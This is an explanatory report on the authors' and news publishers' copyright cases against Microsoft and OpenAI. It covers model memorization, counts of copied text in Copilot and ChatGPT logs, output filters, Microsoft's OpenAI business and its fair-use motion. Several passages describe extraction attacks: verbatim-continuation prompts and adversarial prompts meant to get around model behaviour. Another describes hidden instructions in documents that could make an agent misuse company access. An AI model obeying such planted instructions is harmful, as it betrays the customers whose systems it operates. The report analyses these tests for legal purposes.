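OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, because they consist of numbers that software interprets. Liu and colleagues quote this statement and say their results contradict it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. By their definition, a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They reason that a few opening words can't supply the remaining 300 pages of Harry Potter, so the text must come from the model's parameters.

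A file such as a ZIP archive can hold a copy of a text without containing readable words. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, similarly treat a model's parameters as compressed training data and the prompt as a decoding key. They leave open whether the result is a copy or a derivative work, which is a new work based on the original. The compression is very uneven, so a model may keep only general patterns from one book but nearly every word of another.

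Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object that information about a work is not necessarily a copy of it. Standard software can open a PDF and reproduce it exactly. But extracting text from a language model is unreliable, and researchers do it using what they already know about the text, sometimes including passages from the book itself. Haviv and colleagues compare this to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, or reconstructing an image from a scan of someone's brain activity. They also argue that an encrypted PDF isn't a copy if nobody has the key, although it contains the same information.

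Their objection is convincing for tests that supply half of each passage, and even more so for text that would take 10²¹ attempts to recover. It is much less convincing for Harry Potter and Llama 3.1 70B, where the prompt is a few words long and the same procedure produces the same book every time. The objection may therefore hold for some books but not others within the same model.

Lemley and Cooper think US courts applying current law will most likely take roughly this approach and find a copy only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider that result unsatisfying as policy. When they wrote, no US court had decided the question, and courts in Munich and London had reached opposite conclusions. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, but says he had no clients as of July 2026.

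If a model contains a copy of a book, making or duplicating the model could infringe copyright even if nobody ever prompts it for the book, unless fair use applies. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, the rarity of copying in Copilot's answers would not settle whether the model contains a copy. That rarity would help Microsoft more under a test based on how easily the book can be extracted, especially if the court considers the whole product, including its filters, rather than the model alone.

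## The authors' expert counts copied text in chat logs and in tests

Shawn Shan, a technical expert for the authors, looked for text from their books by searching the 8.2 million Copilot conversations for matching passages and by running an extraction test on OpenAI's GPT models. Microsoft relies on both results. The Authors Guild cites his declaration in the authors' own motion, so he was working for the side that wanted to find copying and had no reason to search carelessly.

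### 24 responses in 8.2 million conversations

Shan searched the logs for text from the 212 books in the authors' case. He found 24 Copilot responses that included 30 words matching one of the books. Ten books had at least one match, and 202 had none. Microsoft divides the matches by the number of conversations:

24 ÷ 8,200,000 ≈ 0.0000029 = 0.00029%

This is about one match per 342,000 conversations.

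The arithmetic is right, but it divides responses by conversations, and a conversation can contain many responses. OpenAI (2026) reports 95 million outputs in its sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 4.75 each on average. If Copilot conversations were about as long, Shan searched roughly 39 million responses, and one in 1.6 million had a match. The mixed units don't make Copilot look better than it is. The rate per response would be lower, and the share of conversations with a match might be too, since several of the 24 responses may come from the same conversation.

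Matches are rare even after allowing for random variation. If the matches were independent of one another, a count of 24 would fit a long-run average of about 15 to 36 in a collection of this size. The top of that range is one match per 230,000 conversations.

Microsoft's brief doesn't define exactly what counts as a match. It refers to "30 matching words" in the logs and to "30-word matches" in the extraction test, which suggests an unbroken run of 30 words. It also doesn't give the lengths of the 24 matches or name the ten books.

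The count also doesn't separate the ways book text can get into an answer. The model may have memorized it, Copilot's search function may have found it on a web page, perhaps in a review, or the user may have entered it. Someone who pastes in a paragraph by John Grisham and asks for an explanation may well get some of it back.

Some of the matching words may not be the author's own. The New York Times and the Daily News publishers removed quoted material before comparing their articles with OpenAI's training data, according to PPC Land (2026). Without a similar step, a search for book text would also match any Bible verse or famous speech an author had quoted. Copilot could therefore have repeated an author's prose from memory in fewer than 24 responses.

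### How many of the conversations were about books?

Microsoft's rate measures how often book text appeared in this collection of conversations. To find how often Copilot repeats a book when someone asks about it, one would have to divide by the number of conversations about the books, which Microsoft doesn't give in its brief. There may be few, given the news keywords.

The 24 matches could mean that Copilot almost never repeats these books, or that it does so fairly often for the few people who ask about them. That depends on how many of the 8.2 million conversations concerned the books. If 1,000 did, and each match came from a different one, the rate would be 2.4%. If 100,000 did, it would be 0.024%. Both conversation counts are invented for illustration.

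Some evidence from ChatGPT supports focusing on the narrower group. OpenAI's expert reviewed 68 alleged cases of repetition that experts for the parties had found in ChatGPT logs. PPC Land reports that he thought the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. OpenAI uses this result to deny that it hides where text comes from, but the result also suggests that repetition mostly happens when a user already has a particular work in mind or when the answer names it.

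The better denominator depends on the question. A court should consider all conversations, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, if it wants to know what people generally use Copilot for. But if a novelist wants to know whether readers can get her text from Copilot, she should consider the conversations in which someone tried.

Even for the first question, the selection of the logs is a problem. The overall rate of matches is

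*r* = *s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₂

where *s* is the share of all Copilot conversations that fit the news keywords, *r*₁ is the rate of matches among those conversations, and *r*₂ is the rate among all the others. Shan's count provides an estimate of *r*₁. It contains no information about *r*₂, which matters far more if most people use Copilot for things other than news.

This is also why the 202 books without a match are weak evidence about Copilot as a whole. In a random sample, finding no matches would at least put an upper limit on the match rate. If a match with a given book has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After finding no matches in 8.2 million random conversations, a researcher could be fairly confident that the true rate for that book was below one in 2.7 million.

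In a hypothetical billion conversations a year, even that limit would allow up to about 370 matches with the book. Because Microsoft selected the conversations, the limit applies only to *r*₁. Copilot might regularly quote a novel to students writing essays even if it never quotes it to people discussing the news.

The ChatGPT logs are useful here because OpenAI describes its 20 million conversations as a random sample. OpenAI's expert searched them for the same 212 books and found 14 instances of verbatim or nearly verbatim text, or one per 1.4 million conversations. The plaintiffs searched a larger, overlapping set of 108 million conversations and found 31 instances, or one per 3.5 million.

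The rate in the Copilot logs was about four times the rate OpenAI's expert found in ChatGPT, and about ten times the rate the plaintiffs' expert found. If the news keywords had removed nearly all the conversations in which Copilot might quote a book, one would expect the Copilot rate to be lower than the others. The experts may have used different matching rules, and Copilot may have retrieved more text from the web, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the keywords biased the Copilot count. The ChatGPT counts are better evidence than the Copilot count that ordinary users rarely receive long passages from these books, even though they concern a different product.

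### 5.3 million attempts to extract the books

In his second exercise, Shan tried to make the GPT models copy. He gave them passages from the books, often hundreds of words long, and told them to continue them word for word. He made about 5.3 million attempts through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers use to send requests to the models.

Microsoft says that fewer than 1% of the attempts produced a 30-word match. OpenAI puts the figure at 0.53%, or about 28,000 attempts. That rate is roughly 1,800 times the rate in the Copilot logs.

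An average of 0.53% could mean that every passage came out once in about 190 attempts, or that the models reproduced a few passages nearly every time and the rest never. Research on memorization makes the second pattern much more likely, as does the authors' own account of the test. According to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026), the authors cite 437 verbatim passages from 43 of the 212 books. That is far fewer than 28,000, presumably because many attempts recovered the same text.

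The percentage of successful attempts also depends on how the expert designs the test. Shan could have raised it by trying only the most famous passages, or lowered it by adding thousands of obscure ones, without any change in what the models had memorized. The number of books and the lengths of the passages are more informative.

Shan's test found copying from 43 of 212 books, or about 20%. The logs had matches for ten, or about 5%. The authors can therefore point to more than four times as many books from the test as from the logs. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Shan ran the test on GPT models with prompts he wrote himself, while the logs held Copilot's answers to its users' own prompts.

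Shan's longest passage was 1,899 words from George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, six or seven pages of a typical paperback. Ahmed and colleagues, who tested newer models from four companies, got no more than 1,091 words in a row from the same novel. They gave the models much less of the book, so Shan's longer passage doesn't mean that the models in the case had memorized more of it.

The longest single passage is 1,899 words, which OpenAI stresses is only 0.62% of the novel. That percentage leaves out any other passages the models may have produced from different chapters. Microsoft describes the results as "small amounts of text," which seems to me the wrong description for a passage of that length.

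Both companies object that nobody would use a chatbot this way. Shan already had the books, as Microsoft points out, and he chose prompts because they produced the text he wanted. OpenAI adds that his techniques don't work in ChatGPT. These are good reasons not to treat the test as representative of ordinary use. But the model must still have memorized most of the 1,899-word passage, because a prompt of a few hundred words doesn't contain the pages that follow it.

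Two tests on news articles by OpenAI's own expert show how much copying depends on the prompt. In its motion against the news publishers, OpenAI (2026) reports that he first asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no repetition in more than 68,000 outputs. He then used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts, which try to get around a model's normal behaviour, on 19 randomly chosen works and recovered an average of 2.3% of each work.

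The news publishers' experts tested much more extensively, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that OpenAI has never released publicly. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested for, and on average less than 4.4% of each work they partly recovered. Even a small percentage can be many works because the collections are so large. The Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, and 1% of those would be 60,000.

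### What a 30-word search misses

A minimum length keeps chance matches out of the count, but it also excludes some real copying.

If the 30 words must be consecutive, one changed word can hide a much longer passage. If Copilot repeats a 59-word passage from a novel but gets the thirtieth word wrong, the answer contains two matching runs of 29 words, and the search finds nothing. The search would also miss an answer with ten separate 25-word quotations, a total of 250 words from the book.

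The ChatGPT results suggest that many matches are close to the minimum length. OpenAI's expert found 14, of which 12 had 32 words or fewer and the other two had 67 and 122. If he also used a minimum of about 30 words, a slightly lower one might have produced a much higher count. In the News cases, a 30-word minimum would have excluded a 29-word passage that OpenAI lists among the longest the experts identified.

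OpenAI also says that none of the 14 matches exceeded 0.017% of a book. This is hard to reconcile with the longest match, which was 122 words. For that to be so small a share, the book would need more than 700,000 words, making it longer than *War and Peace*.

A search for verbatim matches would miss close paraphrases, translations and detailed summaries at any minimum length. One example is the ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones* in the claim that Judge Stein allowed to proceed. The count of 24 therefore includes only fairly long verbatim matches, and the number of answers that might infringe could be higher or lower.

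### Filters between the model and the user

Copilot's filters also limit what the count can show about the model, because the product can have a much lower rate of matching text than the model inside it. In a hypothetical case, if a model wrote 240 answers with matching text and a filter blocked 216 of them, users would see only 24.

OpenAI describes four kinds of protection against repetition, two of which affect what the model memorizes. First, the company removes duplicates from its training data, including near-duplicates since GPT-3 and, for later models, passages that many book reviews quote. Second, its training software goes through the whole dataset before reusing any excerpt, and techniques called dropout and weight decay discourage the model from relying on the details of a single text.

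The other two, refusal training and the output filter, leave the memorized text mostly in place but make it harder to extract. The output filter is a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether an item is probably on a list.

A Bloom filter starts as a long row of zeros. For each passage on the list, several mathematical functions pick positions in the row, and the software changes those positions to one. To check a new piece of text, it applies the same functions. If any of the positions is still zero, the text is definitely not on the list. If all of them are one, it probably is, although other passages may have set those positions by coincidence. With *k* functions, *n* stored passages and *m* positions, the chance of such a false alarm is approximately

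(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

For example, ten positions per passage and seven functions give a false alarm rate of about 0.8%. OpenAI doesn't disclose its settings.

The filter is fast because it doesn't compare answers with the books themselves. But it would let through a memorized passage that OpenAI's tests had missed, and perhaps one with a few words changed.

It isn't clear how much this filter lowers the count in ChatGPT. The 108 million conversations that the plaintiffs searched appear to combine the original 20 million with 88 million from before OpenAI introduced the filter. If it stopped a lot of copying, the earlier conversations should have raised the rate, but the plaintiffs' rate was less than half of what OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million alone. Perhaps the refusals prevent more copying than the filter does, or people seldom ask for book text. The two sides used different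 methods, though, and a fair test would run the same search on conversations from before and after the change.

Microsoft's brief has no comparison of this kind for Copilot. Shan's test shows that OpenAI's models can produce passages from at least 43 of the books, but the logs don't show how often Copilot's filters stopped such a passage or how often users didn't ask for one.

### Why the news numbers are so much higher

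The same 8.2 million conversations contain far more text from news articles. According to *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an expert for the publishers found 59,545 logs, or about one in 138, that shared at least 16 words with news content Copilot had used in answering. An expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting found 51 instances of what Microsoft calls "substantial overlap" with the organization's work, or about one per 161,000 conversations.

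The first number is almost 2,500 times the count for books, but the two searches were very different. A 16-word match is much easier to find than a 30-word one. Microsoft's news keywords were also more likely to pick out conversations about articles than ones about novels, and Copilot often had access to the article when it wrote the answer.

This last difference comes from live retrieval, or grounding. PPC Land describes how it works in ChatGPT's browsing feature, which uses Microsoft's Bing search engine:

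1. ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query and sends it to Bing.
2. Bing returns links and short extracts from the pages, called snippets.
3. ChatGPT chooses the pages that seem relevant and requests their text.
4. The model writes an answer based on what it has received and adds links to the sources.

The process can stop after the second step. OpenAI says it received only Bing's snippets, and never requested the article, in more than 96% of the cases where the publishers allege copying by this feature.

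When Copilot works from a retrieved article, its model can repeat a sentence without having memorized it. The article may have been published that morning, long after the model's training ended, so a filter that checks against a list of passages from the training data may not catch the copying.

The 59,545 matches are therefore poor evidence about what the models memorized. They are better evidence about how closely Copilot follows its sources, but a 16-word match could be a politician's statement that several newspapers printed or the best sentence in an investigation. Microsoft can fairly say that 99% of the conversations had no such match. But it had selected these conversations for their connection to the publishers, and one in 138 is not a negligible rate for a widely used product.

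Microsoft defends retrieval separately from training. It argues that the publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding", as quoted in MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). OpenAI also wants the court to treat the two separately. In October it accused the publishers of confusing training with its browsing feature, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

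Some of the 24 responses in the book count may have quoted an extract that Copilot had just found online. If so, they aren't examples of a model repeating its training data, and Microsoft's case on memorization is slightly stronger than it appears from its own figure.

### The other 24

OpenAI's brief against the news publishers also reports 24 matches, but that is a separate result. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim passages from news articles in the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a rate of 0.00012%, or one per 833,000 conversations. The publishers' experts ran their own searches of ChatGPT logs, and OpenAI puts the rates they found between 0.000002% and 0.00011%.

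| Conversations searched | Text searched for | Expert for | Matches | Matches per conversation |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 8.2 million, Copilot | 212 books | Authors | 24 | 1 in 342,000 |
| 8.2 million, Copilot | News content used in answers | News publishers | 59,545 | 1 in 138 |
| 8.2 million, Copilot | Center for Investigative Reporting's work | The Center | 51 | 1 in 161,000 |
| 20 million, ChatGPT | 212 books | OpenAI | 14 | 1 in 1.4 million |
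| 108 million, ChatGPT | The authors' books | Authors | 31 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 20 million, ChatGPT | News articles | OpenAI | 24 | 1 in 833,000 |

The rows can't be used to rank the products, because the experts used different matching rules and Microsoft selected the Copilot conversations, while OpenAI's sample was random. The Copilot and ChatGPT figures are both 24 by coincidence. They cover different products and different kinds of writing, so the ChatGPT figure can't confirm the Copilot figure.

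Another figure of 24 in Microsoft's brief concerns a search index rather than chatbot answers. Microsoft gave OpenAI parts of the index behind its Bing search engine, and the authors' expert said he had identified eight of their works in an earlier portion and 24 in a later one. Microsoft calls the evidence that the index contained any of the authors' works inconclusive.

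## Microsoft's business with OpenAI's models, up to the sale of GPT-6 Astra

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion and becoming its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed far more computing power than it could afford, and Microsoft wanted advanced AI for its own products. In 2020, Microsoft announced the supercomputer described in the authors' complaint and obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other companies could send requests to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, but only Microsoft could build the model itself into its products.

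Microsoft committed much more money in January 2023 and launched Bing Chat about two weeks later. By 30 June 2026, it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had promised, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. In the year to that date, it recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, about twice what it had invested since 2019. That figure is before the cost of building and running the data centres that OpenAI uses.

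### A smaller share of a more valuable company

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* gives Microsoft's stake at the time as 27%, worth $135 billion. Microsoft now reports a stake of about 25%, counted as if it had converted its investment into ordinary shares. The stake fell partly because OpenAI raised money from other investors.

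Microsoft's share of OpenAI shrank, but it rose in value on paper because new investors paid a high price for theirs. Mostly for this reason, Microsoft reported a net gain of $6.5 billion on its OpenAI investments in the year to June 2026, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. The gain was only $207 million in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). These swings have little to do with how many people use Copilot or buy access to a model.

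The finances also matter for the authors' vicarious liability claim, which depends on profit and control. The authors can easily show that Microsoft makes money from OpenAI. They will find it harder to show that the money came from infringement, since OpenAI would have needed much the same computing power to train on licensed books. And a 25% stake doesn't by itself give Microsoft control over what OpenAI puts into a training set.

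### How much Microsoft earns from OpenAI

*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that the company's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. Revenue from OpenAI had averaged about $6 billion a quarter over the previous four quarters.

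In its annual report, Microsoft said that no customer had provided more than 10% of its revenue. OpenAI's share that year was about 7%. If its share stays at the September level, OpenAI could pass 10% in the current fiscal year. However, Microsoft might not count all of this money as sales to a customer, because it includes a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as payments for Azure.

In October 2025, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI had contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed the commitment a year later. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend that much, and longer once the revenue-sharing payments are subtracted. Microsoft therefore depends on OpenAI continuing to find the money. At the end of June, OpenAI owed it $6.0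 billion, about a quarter of the year's revenue from the partnership.

Microsoft said its AI business passed an annual revenue rate of $37 billion in the quarter to March 2026, up 123% in a year. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis of how much of this revenue comes from OpenAI. The 70% figure is plausible, since the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65% of $37 billion, although this compares a full year's revenue with an annualized rate from one point in the year.

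An estimate of this kind measures OpenAI's importance as a customer, but Microsoft also relies on OpenAI as a supplier. When a law firm subscribes to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the revenue comes from the law firm, even if an OpenAI model writes every answer. Microsoft could therefore lose revenue from other customers if it lost access to OpenAI's models. It doesn't report how much of its other AI revenue depends on them.

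### What Microsoft no longer has to itself

Microsoft said in October 2025 that three of its rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030": its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure's exclusivity for OpenAI's API. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. API exclusivity meant that developers couldn't use a competing cloud to access OpenAI's models for their applications.

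The companies changed the agreement again in April 2026. CentrumXP reports that this allowed OpenAI to work with Amazon and its cloud service, AWS. By September, OpenAI was planning to offer its newest model on AWS, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

In its latest annual report, Microsoft says it will continue to receive revenue-sharing payments and has rights to OpenAI's models and infrastructure "for integration into our products". It doesn't describe those rights as exclusive. Microsoft can still put OpenAI's models in Copilot and sell them through Foundry, but it now competes with Amazon and OpenAI for some of the same customers.

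### Copilot, Claude and Microsoft's own models

Microsoft built all of its early Copilot products on OpenAI's models. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that Microsoft previewed in 2021, used Codex, a descendant of GPT-3. Bing Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot followed in 2023 and used GPT-4. The redesigned consumer Copilot later used GPT-4o.

Microsoft's accounts don't show how much Copilot earns in total. In its 2026 annual report, the company counted the consumer Copilot with Bing under search advertising, Microsoft 365 Copilot with its business software, and GitHub's services with Azure. The Copilot name therefore covers parts of three business segments, and in the lawsuit it covers several products.

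The number of daily Copilot users rose nearly 50% in the quarter to September 2026 and more than fivefold in a year, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of Microsoft's October call with investors. If the rate of matching text per conversation stayed the same, and each person used Copilot as much as before, the number of answers that repeat a book would have risen by the same proportion. The amount of copied text that reaches the public therefore depends on how much people use Copilot as well as on the rate.

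Microsoft has been looking for other suppliers. In September 2025 it began offering Anthropic's Claude models in parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and two months later it announced it would sell them in Foundry. It is also developing its own models, called MAI, in the division that Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft to lead. On the October call, chief executive Satya Nadella said customers could choose among leading models, open-weight models and MAI, and could have OpenAI's and Anthropic's models compete on the same programming task.

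The evidence that this reduces Microsoft's dependence is still fairly weak. AlphaSense reports that Foundry's revenue from open-source models had grown tenfold in a year, and that five times as many customers were building AI agents with more than one model. Microsoft gave no starting figures, so both could have grown from very little. Microsoft also aims for MAI to nearly match each leading model three to six months after its release, while spending far less on training. That would make MAI a cheaper substitute for much everyday work, but customers who want the best model would still need another supplier.

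These changes also complicate general claims about Copilot. If Claude or MAI writes a Copilot answer, searching that answer for book text tests a model outside the authors' case. This was probably less of a problem for older conversations, from when Copilot relied more heavily on OpenAI, but it would affect any attempt to apply the count to the products Microsoft sells now.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

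Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 through Foundry's Limited Access Program. Only selected customers could use it at first, and other participants got access over the following days. By 14 September, Microsoft had updated its launch post to say that the model was generally available to all Foundry customers. When Microsoft filed its motion on 4 September, it had announced Astra and begun the rollout, but most businesses couldn't yet buy access.

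The post opens, "The next era of enterprise AI will not be defined by chat experiences." Microsoft presents Astra mainly as an agent, a system that can work through a long task with limited supervision. A user gives it an open-ended goal, and it makes a plan, carries it out using software, and returns a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. Microsoft's examples include finding the cause of a software bug and proposing a fix, building dashboards in Power BI, and updating customer records.

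Astra can do some of this through what Microsoft calls computer use. Software usually exchanges data with other software through an API, but many older business systems don't have one. For those systems, Astra can interpret what is on the screen and operate the application as a person would. Constellation Research says Astra also outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on some benchmarks.

The authors' expert searched chat conversations in the Copilot logs. An agent preparing a report might read dozens of documents and write many pages without asking the user anything. It could reproduce text from a source it has opened, or from memory, in a file that would never appear in a chat log. Nobody has published a count of copied book text in this kind of work, and there is no good reason to assume the rate would match Copilot's.

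Microsoft's basic price matches OpenAI's standard price, according to Constellation Research. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a customer would pay about $1.30 to send Astra a 100,000-word novel and $6.50 for an answer of the same length, excluding any extra tokens the model uses for planning. At the higher rates for requests with a long context, meaning a lot of text for the model to consider at once, the same amounts of text would cost $2.60 and $9.75.

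Microsoft also sells a version that processes data only in the United States, for 10% more. Customers who repeatedly send the same material can store it and pay a tenth of the usual input price to reuse it. With the general release, Microsoft added an option to reserve capacity for applications that need a guaranteed speed. Since OpenAI charges the same basic price, Microsoft competes mostly on these services and on its existing relationships with large companies.

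The post's safeguards are mainly about what an agent might do. A web page or document could contain hidden instructions meant to make Astra misuse its access to a company's systems. Microsoft advises customers to give the model narrow permissions, restrict it to approved resources, require a person's approval for important actions, and keep records of what it does. Foundry also has identity checks, encryption and content filters. Microsoft says the customer's prompts and the model's outputs are not used for training, but the post has nothing about copyright or the repetition of training text.

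The post also covers only Foundry and gives no date for Astra's arrival in Microsoft's Copilot products. Astra was OpenAI's newest model for only about two months, until GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded it in November. Neither model is among the seven in the authors' case.

Microsoft may also have had a smaller part in creating Astra than in creating the models the authors are suing over. Constellation Research reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips at its Stargate site in Texas. The authors argue that Microsoft built and ran the computers used to train the older models, and they would need different facts to argue the same about Astra. Selling access to Astra might give them another basis for a claim, but it is a separate act from copying books to train the model.

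### What the Critical rating means

Constellation Research describes Astra as OpenAI's first model with "critical cybersecurity capability". Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing risks of severe harm, and High is the level below. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

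A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. A model that can only explain a known attack, or help a skilled hacker write part of one, would fall well short of either test.

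The framework requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases a model at the High level. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, since someone could steal or misuse the model before its release. OpenAI first gave Astra to customers in a programme called Daybreak, and Microsoft also began with limited access. The rating was probably one reason for the gradual release, although companies often release models in stages for simpler reasons, such as a shortage of computing capacity.

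The Critical rating has no direct connection with memorization, because a model could be extremely good at finding software flaws and still have memorized very little of any novel. Only a test of Astra could show how much book text it can reproduce.

### Microsoft's promise to defend its customers

In September 2023, twelve days before the Authors Guild sued OpenAI, Microsoft responded to businesses' worries about copyright by promising to defend commercial customers if a third party sued them for infringement over their use of Copilot or its output. Microsoft would also pay any resulting judgment or settlement. Customers had to leave the product's filters and other safeguards on, and they weren't covered if they had tried to produce infringing material, for instance by giving Copilot text they had no right to use.

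That November, Microsoft extended the promise to customers who build their own applications with OpenAI's models on Azure. These customers control more of the system, so Microsoft set more conditions:

- The application's standing instructions must tell the model not to infringe copyright.
- For text, the customer must switch on a detector for known protected material and a filter against attempts to get around the safeguards.
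- The customer must test the application for output that reproduces other people's work, deal with any significant problem, and keep a report that it can give Microsoft if someone sues.

Microsoft sells Astra through the same Azure OpenAI service, so the promise should cover it too, unless Microsoft has changed the terms. But a business that used prompts like those in the authors' extraction test would almost certainly lose its protection. The promise covers ordinary use with the safeguards on, and judging by the chat logs, long copied passages from books are rare in such use. Microsoft can therefore offer the promise fairly cheaply, at least for books, while leaving customers to do much of the work of preventing copying.

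The promise covers only claims against customers over how they use the product and what it writes. It gives authors no right to payment, and it doesn't resolve whether OpenAI could lawfully train on their books.

Microsoft's accounts give little sign that it expects a ruinous loss in court. As of June 2026, it had set aside $553 million for all its legal disputes and thought that further losses of about $400 million were reasonably possible. The $553 million equals about five days of its revenue from OpenAI at the September quarter's rate. The part of the annual report that gives these figures describes only one dispute individually, an Irish privacy case about LinkedIn. But accounting rules require a company to set money aside only when a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount, so the lack of a large reserve for the authors' case doesn't mean Microsoft expects to win.

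## 4 September 2026: Microsoft asks the court to declare training lawful

In the Books cases, Microsoft asks Judge Stein to rule without a trial that training a general-purpose LLM on copyrighted works is fair use. It also asks for summary judgment on every claim the authors brought against it.

The first request is much broader than the second. The authors are suing over their books and seven OpenAI models, but the proposed holding would cover every kind of copyrighted work and every general-purpose model. Judge Stein could rule for Microsoft on narrower grounds, such as by finding that these authors have no evidence of harm from these models. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did something like this in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary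 Judgment* (2025), he ruled for Meta but added that he had not found Meta's training lawful. He wrote that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and had no evidence to support the right one.

Judge Chhabria also explained that if a court rules before certifying a class, the ruling binds only the named plaintiffs. Microsoft still calls the New York suit a "putative" class action, so other writers could presumably sue even if Microsoft wins. A broad ruling might discourage them, but it would not bind other federal judges.

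If training is fair use, there was no infringement, so the claims that Microsoft helped OpenAI infringe or profited from the infringement also fail. A fair use ruling would end the whole case only if the judge accepts that the LibGen downloads and the transfer of parts of Bing's search index were steps in training.

Microsoft accepts that a ruling for training would not make every product built on an LLM lawful, just as the lawfulness of the internet's basic technology doesn't make every website lawful. It says courts would have to judge each product by its own design and function, and concedes that some may fail. The US government, which also wants courts to separate training from output, had called training a highly transformative fair use the day before, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

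This concession also helps Microsoft, because a judge who worries about chatbots copying books can rule now that training is lawful and leave the copying to a later suit against a particular product.

### Reading a book and training on it

Microsoft's argument on the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, starts with why people read books. They read John Grisham's *The Street Lawyer* for entertainment and Stacy Schiff's *Cleopatra* to learn about a historical figure. OpenAI acquired the books as text for building a model that answers prompts, not for either of those purposes or so that anyone else could read them.

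Training reduces the text to relationships among trillions of tokens. Microsoft compares this to using a work as "raw material" for something new. The phrase comes from a 1990 article by Pierre Leval, the judge who later wrote the Google Books ruling.

Microsoft then argues that training extracts things copyright doesn't protect, such as grammar, facts, ideas and writing styles. The immediate aim is generalization, the ability to respond sensibly to text the model has never seen. Microsoft says every stage, from collecting the data onward, serves the ultimate aim of building a tool for communication and learning.

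The claim about unprotected elements is the weakest part of Microsoft's argument. The Authors Guild quotes an OpenAI employee who said that a model's performance is determined by its dataset and "nothing else", and argues that OpenAI wanted books for their good prose. Judge Chhabria rejected Meta's version of the claim. Writers express themselves through their choice and order of words, so statistics about those choices are a product of creative expression, even if a model uses them differently from a reader.

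Judge Alsup accepted a similar point in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the other California case about training on books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) assumed that Anthropic had chosen the authors' books for their expressive qualities. Both judges still found training highly transformative. Microsoft can therefore lose this point and still win the first fair use factor, although the point matters again when the court considers market harm.

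### Google Books, Android and game consoles

Microsoft relies on several cases in which courts allowed a company to copy large amounts of protected material, often whole works, for a new purpose. The most useful is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), because it comes from the Second Circuit and binds Judge Stein. Google had scanned about 20 million books and kept the page images, and users could search the text and see snippets. Microsoft argues that if Google could lawfully do this to build a search tool, OpenAI could lawfully copy books to build a technology with far more uses.

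That comparison leaves out a lot. Google's tool helped people find out about books, and its snippets were too scattered to replace reading one. Even so, the Second Circuit said the case tested the boundaries of fair use. Judge Chhabria also said that Google's database would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas an LLM needs well-written text to produce good text.

Google copied 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code into its Android phone system so that programmers could use commands they already knew. The code did partly the same job in both places, but in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court allowed the copying because it helped create a new platform. Microsoft says training is a stronger case, since a novel does a completely different job in a training set. But copyright protects functional code like Oracle's less strongly than fiction.

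The remaining cases are about video games. Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make games for Sega's console, and Connectix copied PlayStation software to build a program that imitated the console. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, accepted this "intermediate copying" in 1992 and 2000 because the companies needed it to reach the unprotected, functional parts of the code. Microsoft describes training as reverse engineering the components of expression itself.

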